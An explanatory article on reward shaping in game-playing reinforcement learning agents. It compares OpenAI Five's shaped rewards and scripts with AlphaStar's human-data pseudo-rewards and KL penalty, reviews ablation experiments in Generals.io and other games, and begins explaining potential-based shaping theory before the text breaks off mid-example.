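Some other differences are smaller than they look. The 2018 list gave a first-tier tower a weight of 0.75 and a barracks 2, but its formula for buildings tripled these to 2.25 and 6, the same as in 2019, and the split between damage and destruction was also the same. Before the clock adjustment, the 2018 rewards for ending the game totaled 10, as they did in 2019. In 2018, damage to the ancient brought 5, its destruction 2.5, and the win another 2.5, while in 2019 the ancient's health and the win were worth 5 each.

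The lane penalty may not have changed either. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so a penalty of 0.02 at every step would come to 0.15 a second, but the 2018 list omits how often the penalty applied.

The clock adjustment makes more difference. As OpenAI described it in 2018, the adjustment applied to all rewards, so the total of 10 for a victory at minute 40 would have shrunk to about 1.3. Under the 2019 rule, the same victory would earn about 5.65, made up of the full 5 for the win and about 0.65 for the ancient's health. On paper, at least, the later reward put far more weight on winning long games.

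OpenAI introduced the new Aegis reward after adding Roshan, who drops the Aegis, to the game that OpenAI Five played. OpenAI still excluded him in June 2018. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* quotes OpenAI's later announcement that it had added him before a public match on 5 August. OpenAI also gave each team several couriers at first, and switched to the normal single courier on 18 August.

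Team spirit increased in every version, but the figures differ even within June 2018. OpenAI's announcement described an increase from 0 to 1, whereas the list of weights had 0.2 at the start and 0.97 at the end of the experiment then running.

### Who chose the weights?

OpenAI's Dota 2 experts set the reward weights at the start and made only a handful of changes up to June 2018. Berner and colleagues link the later changes to new versions of the game and say the initial choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". Their history of the training run leaves out small changes to the weights, so it does not show when each one was made.

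OpenAI did not test each weight separately. The system was too large to investigate everything, so OpenAI settled many details from early trials or kept its initial choices. OpenAI Five's results therefore show that an agent could become very strong with these weights, but not that 0.006 was the right weight for gold or that every signal helped.

The agent could also beat good human players despite a serious error in its reward, so its wins did not prove that the reward was correct. The version that beat amateur teams in 2018 had trained with a bug that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. OpenAI found that training went better after it fixed this and several other bugs, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward error.

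### What OpenAI scripted

The reward did not influence some important decisions, because OpenAI wrote rules for them. One set of rules determined which of a hero's abilities to strengthen at each level, and another determined which items to buy and in what order. The agent could control when a hero near a shop bought the next item.

The script bought each hero's lasting items in a fixed order. It kept a certain supply of consumables, such as healing items, and stopped buying them after a certain time in the game. Other rules kept roughly the most valuable items in a hero's six active slots and moved the courier between the shop and the heroes.

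Teams need wards, which reveal parts of the map, and human teams usually have their poorest players buy them. OpenAI trained an extra output of the network to predict how each hero would rank in wealth within its team at the end of the game. One item script used these predictions to decide who should buy shared items such as wards.

These scripts also affected what the agent could learn from the gold reward. The agent received the same reward for a unit of gold whether or not the hero later spent it on something useful, but because the scripts bought sensible items, extra gold usually made the hero stronger. If the agent had chosen its own items, it would have had to learn their value indirectly, from later fights and other rewards.

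During training, OpenAI randomly varied the item and ability scripts so that the agent would face opponents with different equipment and abilities. It added items according to how often people bought them for each hero, which was the training system's only use of data from human games. The item lists also contained human knowledge, since OpenAI's team had written them for an earlier scripted bot.

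After its defeats at The International in August 2018, OpenAI planned "to remove the last pieces of scripted logic". It later gave the agent control of buyback but kept the other scripts, because replacing each one took engineering work and could disrupt learning, and the agent had already reached superhuman level. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually have played better without those scripts.

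OpenAI did not use the shaped reward to teach the agent to choose heroes. Training games used random line-ups. For matches where the teams took turns picking, OpenAI used the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams. A separate program then made each pick on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. The picks were therefore chosen to maximize the predicted chance of winning, although the predictions came from games between agents trained on the shaped reward.

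## What was AlphaStar rewarded for besides winning?

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Vinyals and colleagues describe no rewards like OpenAI Five's for gathering resources, killing units or destroying buildings. Under this reward, a loss counted as −1 no matter how much the agent had mined or how long it had survived.

DeepMind also rewarded AlphaStar for playing like people. In some training games, the agent received pseudo-rewards for following a strategy from a recorded human game. Throughout training, DeepMind also penalized it when its action probabilities differed from those of a network trained to imitate people.

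### Following a strategy from a human game

The training program picked a human game at random and summarised a player's strategy in a statistic called z. The first part of z is the build order, which Vinyals and colleagues define as the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The second part records which units, buildings, effects (such as a storm that a unit casts over an area) and upgrades (lasting improvements that a player researches) appeared during the game. Liu (2021) adds in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that the human game had to match the race and map of the agent's own game.

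The agent received z as an input specifying which strategy to follow. David Choi of DeepMind, who helped design the system, explains in his 2020 master's thesis that z can be treated as an extra part of the agent's first observation. A single network could therefore learn many strategies and switch between them according to z.

This can help with plans that pay off only when complete, such as the switch to air units described earlier. Choi's example is the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. Using it well takes several buildings, extra research and careful handling. If z comes from a game in which a human used Banshees, even constructing the first of these buildings brings the agent closer to the human's build order, and the pseudo-reward reflects this whether or not the attack succeeds.

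Choi gives another reason for using human games. Agents that only play each other may develop strategies of little use against people, and DeepMind intended to test AlphaStar against people.

### Comparing two build orders

The program compared the agent's build order with the one in z by *edit distance*, the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other. Liu identifies the measure as Levenshtein distance, in which a change means inserting an item, deleting one or replacing one with another. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ items of one list and the first $j$ items of the other, then

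$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + c \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest items are the same and 1 if they are different. The distance between a list and an empty list is the number of items in it.

Suppose build orders had five items instead of 20, and a human Protoss player built a Gateway (for ground troops), an Assimilator (to collect gas), a Cybernetics Core (to unlock better units), a Nexus (a second base) and a Stargate (for aircraft). The table compares this build order with five the agent might follow.

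| Agent's build order | Difference from the human's | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Nexus, Stargate | None | 0 |
| Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Zealot, Stargate | A soldier replaces the second base | 1 |
| Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus, Cybernetics Core, Stargate | Two items change places | 2 |
| Gateway, Zealot, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Nexus | An early soldier pushes the Stargate off the list | 2 |
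| Forge and four Photon Cannons | No item in common | 5 |

In the fourth row, only the Gateway is in the same position on both lists, so comparing them position by position would give four differences. The edit distance is 2, because deleting the Zealot and adding a Stargate at the end turns one list into the other. An agent that inserts one extra soldier and then returns to the plan therefore loses little reward.

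The last row is a cannon rush, in which a player sneaks defensive towers into the enemy's base at the start of the game. Its distance from the human's build order is the largest possible, whether or not it wins.

### Comparing units and upgrades

For the second part of z, the program used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries in which two lists of equal length differ. Suppose the list had only six entries: Stalkers, Oracles, Observers, Photon Cannons, psionic storms and the Blink upgrade. If the human's game included Stalkers, Oracles and Blink, and the agent's included Stalkers, Observers and Blink, the lists would differ on Oracles and Observers, so the distance would be 2.

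This comparison does not depend on order. The definition of z suggests that each entry records only whether something appeared. If so, the comparison does not depend on quantity either, and ten Stalkers count the same as one.

The Observer in this example is a unit that can detect invisible enemies. A human who never faced any may have had no reason to build one. But if the agent's opponent attacks with invisible units, the agent needs an Observer, and building it adds 1 to the distance. The human's choices were partly responses to a different opponent from the one the agent faces.

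### When the pseudo-rewards applied

Vinyals and colleagues say that the pseudo-rewards measure these distances, but don't say when the agent received them. Liu gives a more specific account, based on the small-scale reproduction described in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021). In that account, the human game ran alongside the agent's, and at every step the program turned the difference between them into a negative reward.

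On this account, the pseudo-reward was dense whenever it was active, and it also depended on timing. An agent that built the right things more slowly than the human would be penalized until it caught up, because its list would be shorter than the human's.

The total penalty for a mistake depends on whether the program penalizes the current distance at every step or only increases in distance. Suppose the agent leaves out one building early in a ten-minute game, with about 1,500 decisions still to come, and never makes up for it. The first version would penalize the agent about 1,500 times for that building, and the second would penalize it once. Liu's description fits the first version better, though a reproduction is weaker evidence than DeepMind's own code.

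Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose each type was switched on independently for each game. If there were two types, one for the build order and one for the rest of z, both would be off in 56 per cent of games. If there were four, with separate types for the build order, units and buildings, effects, and upgrades, all of them would be off in about 32 per cent.

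### Weighing resemblance against winning

Each pseudo-reward, such as the one for matching a build order, had its own value function, which predicted how much of that reward the agent would still receive. A separate value function predicted the result of the game, so an agent that was following its strategy closely but losing would not appear to be in a good position.

The policy still had to serve all these aims at once. Training minimised a *loss*, a single number that combined the errors and penalties, and every reward contributed to it with its own weight. Roughly speaking, training pushed the probability of an action up or down according to

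$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}_{\text{win}} + \sum_k w_k \hat{A}_k$$

where $\hat{A}_{\text{win}}$ is the action's advantage for the result, $\hat{A}_k$ is its advantage for pseudo-reward $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that pseudo-reward relative to the result.

For example, suppose that an unplanned early attack would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.10. If the attack also adds one edit to the build order, penalized once with weight $w$, the net advantage is $0.10 - w$. Training then encourages the attack if $w$ is 0.05 but discourages it if $w$ is 0.2, even though the attack would win more games.

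Vinyals and colleagues put the weights in supplementary files and do not say in the article how large a departure from the human strategy would cancel out a win. The 25 per cent figure does not show this either, because it measures how often a pseudo-reward applied, and an infrequent reward can still have a large weight.

### The penalty for departing from human play

The other addition compared the agent's action probabilities with those of the imitation network, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. One common form of this measure is

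$$\text{KL} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the current policy's probability of action $a$, and $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the imitation network's probability of the same action in the same situation. The divergence is zero when all the probabilities match, and it grows fastest when the agent favours something that people almost never do.

Suppose the agent has two possible actions and chooses one of them half the time. If the imitation network would choose that action 20 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.22. If the network would choose it only 0.1 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 2.76, more than twelve times as much.

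This penalty is part of the loss, not a reward, so it does not depend on credit assignment. For every recorded situation, the learning program can compute both sets of probabilities and adjust the agent's network directly to bring them closer, without waiting for the end of the game or estimating which earlier action caused the difference. The penalty can therefore affect every decision, even in a game where all the pseudo-rewards are off.

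An agent that loses reward for unusual play may also learn to avoid situations where it expects to play unusually later. By contrast, a penalty in the loss changes only the action probabilities in the situations the agent reaches, because the value functions do not predict the penalty.

The imitation network was a much weaker player than the finished agents. On Battle.net's rating scale, the imitation agents scored between 3,544 and 3,947, depending on their race, even after DeepMind trained them further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The finished agents scored between 5,835 and 6,275. The penalty therefore pulled a Grandmaster-level agent towards the habits of a weaker player. A small pull can still be useful if it stops the agent from forgetting strategies it will need later.

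### How a win reached the opening

Even with these additions, AlphaStar still had to learn from the result. Over many games, TD(λ) used each win or loss to update the value estimates for the positions that led to it, and V-trace used those estimates to evaluate individual actions.

The upgoing update, UPGO, could carry a good result back more directly. Its return from step $t$ is

$$G_t^U = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1}^U & \text{if the next action is at least as good as expected} \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

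To judge the next action, the algorithm compares the value estimate before it with the reward and estimate after it.

Suppose an agent makes five decisions and then wins. Its estimates of the result before each decision are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The third decision looks like a mistake, because the estimate then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upgoing return for the first two decisions is 0.5, the estimate just before the mistake, so they receive no blame for it. The upgoing return for the other three is the actual result, +1, so even the mistake gets some credit because the agent recovered from it.

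Pseudo-rewards could influence an agent's opening much more easily than the reward for winning could. If Liu is right about the timing, an agent that built the wrong thing lost pseudo-reward within moments, while the effect on the result might not become clear for several minutes.

### Individual goals in the prototype

An earlier version of AlphaStar played two professionals in matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. DeepMind gave each agent in that version's training league its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and also build more of a certain unit. DeepMind adjusted these objectives during training.

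DeepMind used these goals to make the league more varied. An agent with an incentive to build a certain unit might find a strategy that other agents would have given up on too soon, and the rest of the league would then have to learn to beat it. The announcement gives neither a formula for the extra incentives nor their weight relative to winning.

DeepMind selected the agents for its matches from the league's *Nash distribution*, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit. This mixture was based on game results, whatever goals the agents had been trained with. An agent whose goal led it to build one unit too often would therefore have little place in the mixture if others could beat it easily.

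The league's strategies changed over its 14 days of training. Early agents favoured risky attacks with Photon Cannons or invisible Dark Templars. Later ones built more workers than their base seemed to need, or sacrificed two Oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy. Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO, lost 5–0 to the prototype and said it had shown him strategies he had not thought of. The prototype first learned from human games but evidently did more than copy them, although the announcement does not show how much the agents' individual goals contributed.

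### A bias towards human openings

Both the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty can make an agent prefer a human strategy when a less familiar one would win more often. The build-order pseudo-reward covers only the first 20 items, so it mainly biases the opening. The reward for matching units and upgrades can affect choices much later, when the agent should be responding to what its opponent has built.

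How strong this bias is also depends on where the strategies came from. DeepMind's collection of games came from players rated above 3,500, the top 22 per cent. Many of these players were far weaker than the finished agents, so a strategy picked from the whole collection could easily have been one the agent had outgrown.

AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people cannot do as flexibly. Vinyals and colleagues say that it did not seem to exploit this ability, a result DeepMind welcomed. They attribute this to the agent's initial training on human games. If AlphaStar had been rewarded more for winning and less for resembling human players, it might have relied more on its mechanical advantages.

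Several features of training limited the bias. DeepMind often turned off the pseudo-rewards, and also trained the agent without z, which left it free to choose its own strategy. Imitation training had partly prepared the network for this, because DeepMind had blanked out z 10 per cent of the time.

In the Battle.net games against people, AlphaStar played without z, so it had no assigned build order to follow when an opponent did something unexpected. But some bias could remain, because the same network had learned to play both with and without z, and the KL penalty had applied in both cases.

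### How the league punished weaknesses

The league was another check, since an agent would lose games if it used a human opening that its opponents could beat. DeepMind trained three *main agents*, one for each race, alongside nine *exploiters*. It regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as opponents, and by the end of training the league had almost 900 players.

A main agent spent half its games against past players, chosen so that the hardest opponents came up most often. Each opponent had a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating it and $p$ is positive. If $p$ were 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would have a weight of 0.25 and one that it beat 90 per cent of the time would have a weight of 0.01, so the agent would meet the harder opponent 25 times as often. Another 35 per cent of its games were ordinary self-play, and the rest were mainly against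 past exploiters and against earlier main agents that it could no longer beat.

The three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. Suppose a main agent always followed a slow human opening that left it vulnerable to an early attack. A main exploiter could learn that attack and win repeatedly, even if the attack was useless against anyone else. Each loss would reduce the main agent's reward, so it would learn either to defend against the attack or to change its opening. The six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

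Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of exploiters in a smaller experiment on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The experiment did not measure how much of the improvement came from correcting a bias towards human play.

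The exploiters also began as copies of the imitation network, which was trained on human games. Each time DeepMind added a main exploiter to the league, it reset that exploiter to the imitation network. League exploiters had a 25 per cent chance of a reset at the same point. Resets made it easier to find many different weaknesses, but because the exploiters always started from human habits, they might have missed a weakness that only a very unusual strategy could exploit. Vinyals and colleagues did find that the exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more slowly.

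DeepMind also used z to create test opponents. It trained agents to follow 17 strategies, including a cannon rush and an early attack with flying units, and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents got better at beating them as training went on. This is good evidence that the main agents could handle a range of known strategies, though people had chosen all 17.

### Criticism of the reliance on human data

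Liu argues that AlphaStar depended too heavily on human knowledge. AlphaGo used human games to train its first policy, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. AlphaStar used human games for its first policy, its pseudo-rewards and its KL penalty. Liu accepts that the pseudo-rewards improved learning and that the KL penalty made it more stable, but says both discouraged the agent from exploring new tactics.

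The comparison with Go is limited because AlphaGo Zero could discover good play by searching ahead and AlphaStar could not. Vinyals and colleagues found that human data was critical to AlphaStar's performance.

Liu also examined the 90 published games of the final agents and found their strategies repetitive. The Protoss agent nearly always harassed its opponent with Adept units and then Oracles, whatever race it faced. The Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers in 93.3 per cent of its games. Liu contrasts this with the professional player Classic, who used six different tactics in six games of a 2019 tournament final.

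These games are weak evidence that the pseudo-rewards caused the repetition. DeepMind sampled many human strategies to keep the agents varied, and the agents in these games were playing without z. Liu instead blames league training, which taught each agent a single best response to a mixture of opponents. Repetition also did AlphaStar little harm on Battle.net, where it used anonymous accounts and opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly measure how exploitable the agents were over repeated games.

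One defeat Liu describes bears more directly on human data. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual cannon rush, which appears in human games. A human opponent used a small variation, building two Pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack the buildings and didn't destroy the cannon in time, and AlphaStar lost. Liu suggests that more training might have reduced the problem. The defeat shows that AlphaStar's defence did not generalise well, but it can't show whether an agent with less human data would have defended better.

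Liu's objection about generality is harder to answer. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to include in z required knowledge of StarCraft, and that imitation learning works only where there are many human examples. Without such examples, a designer could not build AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards or KL penalty in the same way and would need another source of guidance.

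## How much did the extra rewards speed up learning?

OpenAI and DeepMind tested the effect of the extra rewards only in experiments smaller than their full training runs. Researchers working on simpler strategy games have since made cleaner comparisons. Agents with the extra rewards usually learned faster, but in several of these experiments agents rewarded only for winning also became good players.

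### Dota 2 with only wins and losses

Berner and colleagues trained a small-scale agent that was rewarded only for the game's result. To their surprise, it learned to beat their scripted bot consistently. The bot, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, had a TrueSkill rating of 100. The agent reached 155, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. A difference of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80 per cent win rate, so the agent was between six and seven such steps above the bot and about twelve below that version of OpenAI Five.

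Learning from results alone was also slow. Berner and colleagues report "a large penalty to sample efficiency" compared with training on the shaped reward, meaning that the agent needed far more play to reach the same skill. They plot both learning curves but do not state a ratio. In their other small experiments, which used the shaped reward and covered about a week of training, many agents passed a skill rating of 150 and some passed 175, a level they still describe as quite early in OpenAI Five's development.

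The researchers also watched the agent's games. It seemed to play the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. A terminal reward spreads through the value function from the last segments of a game back to the first, which could explain this pattern, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

The comparison changed both the reward and the horizon. The agent trained only on results had a horizon of one hour, while the shaped-reward agent had a horizon of 180 seconds. OpenAI had good reason to give the first agent a longer horizon, but the extra noise this adds may account for part of the slowdown. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed at least one more run, with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon. In practice, though, one benefit of a shaped reward is that it lets an agent learn with a short horizon.

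Luck is unlikely to explain how far the agent got, since four identical runs with the shaped reward typically differed by only about 2 points. The more serious limitation is that OpenAI did not continue the experiment to professional level. With more time, learning from results might have caught up or stalled well below the professionals.

### Sharing reward between teammates

OpenAI also tested team spirit, the setting that determines how much of a hero's reward comes from its team's average. To compare learning speeds, Berner and colleagues counted how many versions of the network each run went through before it first reached a given rating $T$:

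$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needed to reach } T}{\text{versions the experiment needed to reach } T}$$

A speedup of 2 means that the experiment got there in half as many versions.

Agents with a team spirit of 0, where each hero kept its own rewards, learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. Agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those at 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

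Berner and colleagues expected a setting of 1.0 to be best later in training, but these experiments ended too early to test that. They do show that the best reward for a weak agent can be the wrong one for a stronger agent. If OpenAI had judged the settings only by how fast agents reached 125, it would have chosen the most selfish one.

### What human data added to AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's use of human data by adding one component at a time. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. They limited training to 10¹⁰ steps, which would take about two days at the rate they report for the full system. The finished agents trained for 44 days.

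The last column of the table converts the Elo differences into expected win rates.

| Training | Elo | Expected win rate against the agent in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | – |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | 99% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | 62% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 90% |
| The same, with the strategy statistic z and its pseudo-rewards | 1,540 | 69% |

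On the same scale, the game's built-in Very Easy and Elite bots are rated 418 and 603. The agent without human data learned only from the results of its games, and it ended up weaker than the Very Easy bot. This is the closest AlphaStar equivalent to OpenAI's experiment, and its result was much worse.

Most of the gap of nearly 1,400 points between the first and last rows came from imitation. When Vinyals and colleagues trained the imitation agent further on wins and losses, it gained only 84 points. The KL penalty, which is not a reward, added another 380. Only the last step, which added 140 points, involved the pseudo-rewards.

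Even those 140 points may not all come from the pseudo-rewards, because the same step gave the agent z as an input. Having a strategy to follow could help by itself. The imitation network had learned to play according to z, so if the KL penalty compared the two networks with the same z, it would already have pushed the agent towards the chosen strategy. Testing an agent with z and the KL penalty but no pseudo-rewards would have shown how much the pseudo-rewards added, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report such a test.

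Imitation and the KL penalty had already given the agent many human strategies before the pseudo-rewards were added. The pseudo-rewards might have made a larger difference to an agent that started from random parameters, which would have had far more to learn. The experiment also doesn't show that learning from results alone would have failed with the full 44 days of training.

### A cleaner comparison in Generals.io

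*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) avoided several of these problems. It trained agents for an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the cells near its own territory. More land produces more soldiers, so a small early lead can grow quickly.

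The researchers trained eight agents that differed only in their reward and their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. Four received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other four received the same reward plus the change, from one turn to the next, in a score based on the two players' armies ($a$ and $a'$) and land ($l$ and $l'$):

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

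"Clip" limits each fraction to the range from −1 to 1. If two players have equal armies and equal land, and one gains a 10 per cent lead in land, its score rises from 0 to about 0.11. It earns a reward of 0.11, and it loses the same amount if the lead disappears. A 30 per cent lead earns 0.3, and a larger lead earns no more than that.

Straka and colleagues did not discount rewards for either group of agents, so unlike OpenAI, they did not have to change the horizon along with the reward. They then played all the agents against one another at different stages of training.

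| Training iterations | Agents with extra reward compared with win/loss agents |
|---|---|
| First 1,500 | Behind on average |
| 2,500 to 6,000 | Ahead in all four pairs with the same seed |
| 5,000 (about 24 hours) | Ahead by about 149 Elo, winning 75% of direct games |
| 10,000 (about 48 hours) | Ahead by 93 Elo, winning 65% of direct games |

The agents with extra reward started more slowly, possibly because the first training games were so easy to win that rewarding army and land was a distraction. By 10,000 iterations, they led by an average of 93 Elo, but the lead varied widely. Two of the four pairs were practically level, while in the other two the agent with extra reward led by 152 and 219. With only four pairs, it is hard to tell how fast the advantage was shrinking, or whether it would have disappeared.

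Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training. They did not continue the comparison, but they trained a larger agent on wins and losses alone for seven days on four GPUs, using roughly ten times as much play. That agent ranked first in the game's weekly standings for ten weeks in a row and won 189 of its 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever.

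This is the best evidence so far that an agent can reach the top of a real-time strategy game without extra reward or human examples. The agent also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier bot trained with both, and lost the other because of a connection failure. That match does not show that the simpler reward was better, since the new agent also had a different network and training method. When the earlier bot's developers compared versions with and without extra reward, the version with it won 71.9 per cent of their games. They reported that without the extra reward, self-play led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

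The winning agent still needed easier games at the start of training. On a full-size map, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent playing at random almost never finds and captures the enemy's. Straka and colleagues found that training directly on such maps was ineffective. They began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on whenever the agent won at least 60 per cent of its test games against a random player. The agent's reward depended only on who won, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the game to design the training games. OpenAI's agent may have had less need for easier games, because in Dota 2 the creeps attack buildings by themselves, and a game between two unskilled teams can still produce a winner.

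Generals.io is also much simpler than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. The agent's training games averaged about 730 turns, compared with roughly 20,000 steps in a game of Dota 2, and the agent chose from fewer than 5,000 possible moves each turn. Its success makes it more plausible that a Dota 2 or StarCraft II agent could do the same, but doesn't show how much more training that would take.

### Other games

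*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test in CodeCraft, a game designed by the paper's author in which each player controls a small fleet of drones. The usual reward combined a bonus of 2 for winning with the change in the player's share of all the drones, weighted by cost and adjusted for damage. Agents that received only the bonus learned to play, but after 125 million samples they were less capable than agents trained on the same number of samples with the usual reward. The author normally trained eight agents for each version, so the result does not depend on one unlucky run.

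He did not adjust the other settings for the simpler reward, and acknowledges that this favoured the usual one. For example, the discount factor was 0.999, so in a five-minute game with six decisions a second, a win at the end had only about 17 per cent of its full weight at the start. This discount is much less of a problem for an agent rewarded throughout the game. Any fair comparison of rewards has to deal with the choice of settings. Fixed settings may suit only one of the rewards, but if the researcher changes them, the reward is no longer the only difference.

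In some games, agents made little progress without extra reward. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for testing learning algorithms, added rewards for damage because its standard algorithms could not learn to play well when the only reward came from winning or losing each round. Rounds in fighting games are much shorter than games of Dota 2, so game length alone does not determine whether agents can learn from the result.

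*Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) found that well-designed extra rewards significantly improved performance and training time in a capture-the-flag game. The comparison is less relevant to OpenAI Five because the game already rewarded events such as grabbing the flag or tagging an opponent.

Faster learning also helps little if the agent learns the wrong thing. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents in µRTS, a small strategy game built for research, against an opponent that moved mostly at random. Their shaped reward gave 5 for a win but 7 for every combat unit the agent built. In one example, an agent trained on this reward had learned to gather resources, build an army and attack, but still had not won after 6,000 time steps.

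Huang and Ontañón trained another agent on wins and losses alone, but at first let a helper trained on the shaped reward choose most of its moves. This agent learned almost as quickly as those trained directly on the shaped reward, and in the corresponding example it was about to win by step 440. The shaped reward evidently helped the agent find situations it could learn from, even though the agent never received that reward.

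### Was the extra reward necessary?

Berner and colleagues write that the extra signals were "important for successful training". Their experiment supports this if success means reaching a high level in a reasonable time. But an agent can learn Dota 2 without the signals, since theirs did, at least well enough to beat a scripted bot.

Reaching professional level from results alone could have taken OpenAI much more time or hardware. Rerun, its second full training run, took two months. If learning from results alone needed 2.5 times as many updates, a similar run would take five months. That multiplier is only an illustration, and the true one could be much larger. OpenAI could have tried to keep to two months by using more machines. In its experiments, agents trained with a batch eight times as large reached a rating of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer updates, but each update used roughly eight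 times the computing power. On those figures, keeping to two months would have taken about eight times as much hardware, although Berner and colleagues thought larger batches might help more later in training.

Generals.io is much faster to simulate than Dota 2. Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator that can play more than 40 million turns a second on a single GPU, or over 50,000 average games, not counting the computation needed to choose good moves. OpenAI had to run the real Dota 2 program, with each game at about half its normal speed. A reward that reduces the number of games needed is far more useful when games are that slow to produce.

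It is too strong to say that OpenAI Five required extra rewards. It more plausibly needed them to reach professional level with a practical amount of compute, but that is still a guess, because nobody has measured how much compute a professional-level agent trained only on results would need. The case for AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards is weaker. In small-scale tests by Vinyals and colleagues, human data made an enormous difference, but an agent with imitation and the KL penalty reached 1,400 of the final 1,540 Elo points without any pseudo-reward.

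## Can extra reward be added without changing the best policy?

Extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if whatever the agent gains from it is subtracted again by the end of the game. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) for a kind of extra reward called *potential-based shaping*. Neither OpenAI Five's reward nor AlphaStar's additions meet the conditions of the proof, although some parts come close.

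### The theorem

The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. It is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent generally gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this holds even if the potential is a bad guess, as long as the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode (here, a game).

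The proof adds up the extra reward over a whole episode, from the first state $s_0$ to the last state $s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last cancels out of the sum because it is added once and subtracted once. For example, the agent receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses Φ(s₁) when it leaves one step later, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s₁). Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent's actions cannot affect the first state, and the last has a potential of zero, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

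The values of all policies shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. This is useful for neural networks, which rarely find the exact optimum in a game as large as Dota 2.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward for moving between states does not have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment, but not necessarily in all of them. OpenAI Five's reward could lack this form and still lead to the best way of playing Dota 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

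### The last state

The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With the extra reward, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

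Setting both potentials to zero solves the problem. If γ is 1, any other number also works, as long as every final state has the same potential. The condition also applies when a designer cuts off an episode after a fixed number of steps, since any state could then be the last.

### A bonus that makes an agent circle

Suppose a small world has four places: Start, Bridge, Gate and Goal. From Start, the agent can only go to Bridge. From Bridge, it can go to Gate or back to Start, and Gate leads to Goal, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. To help the agent find its way, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every arrival at Bridge.

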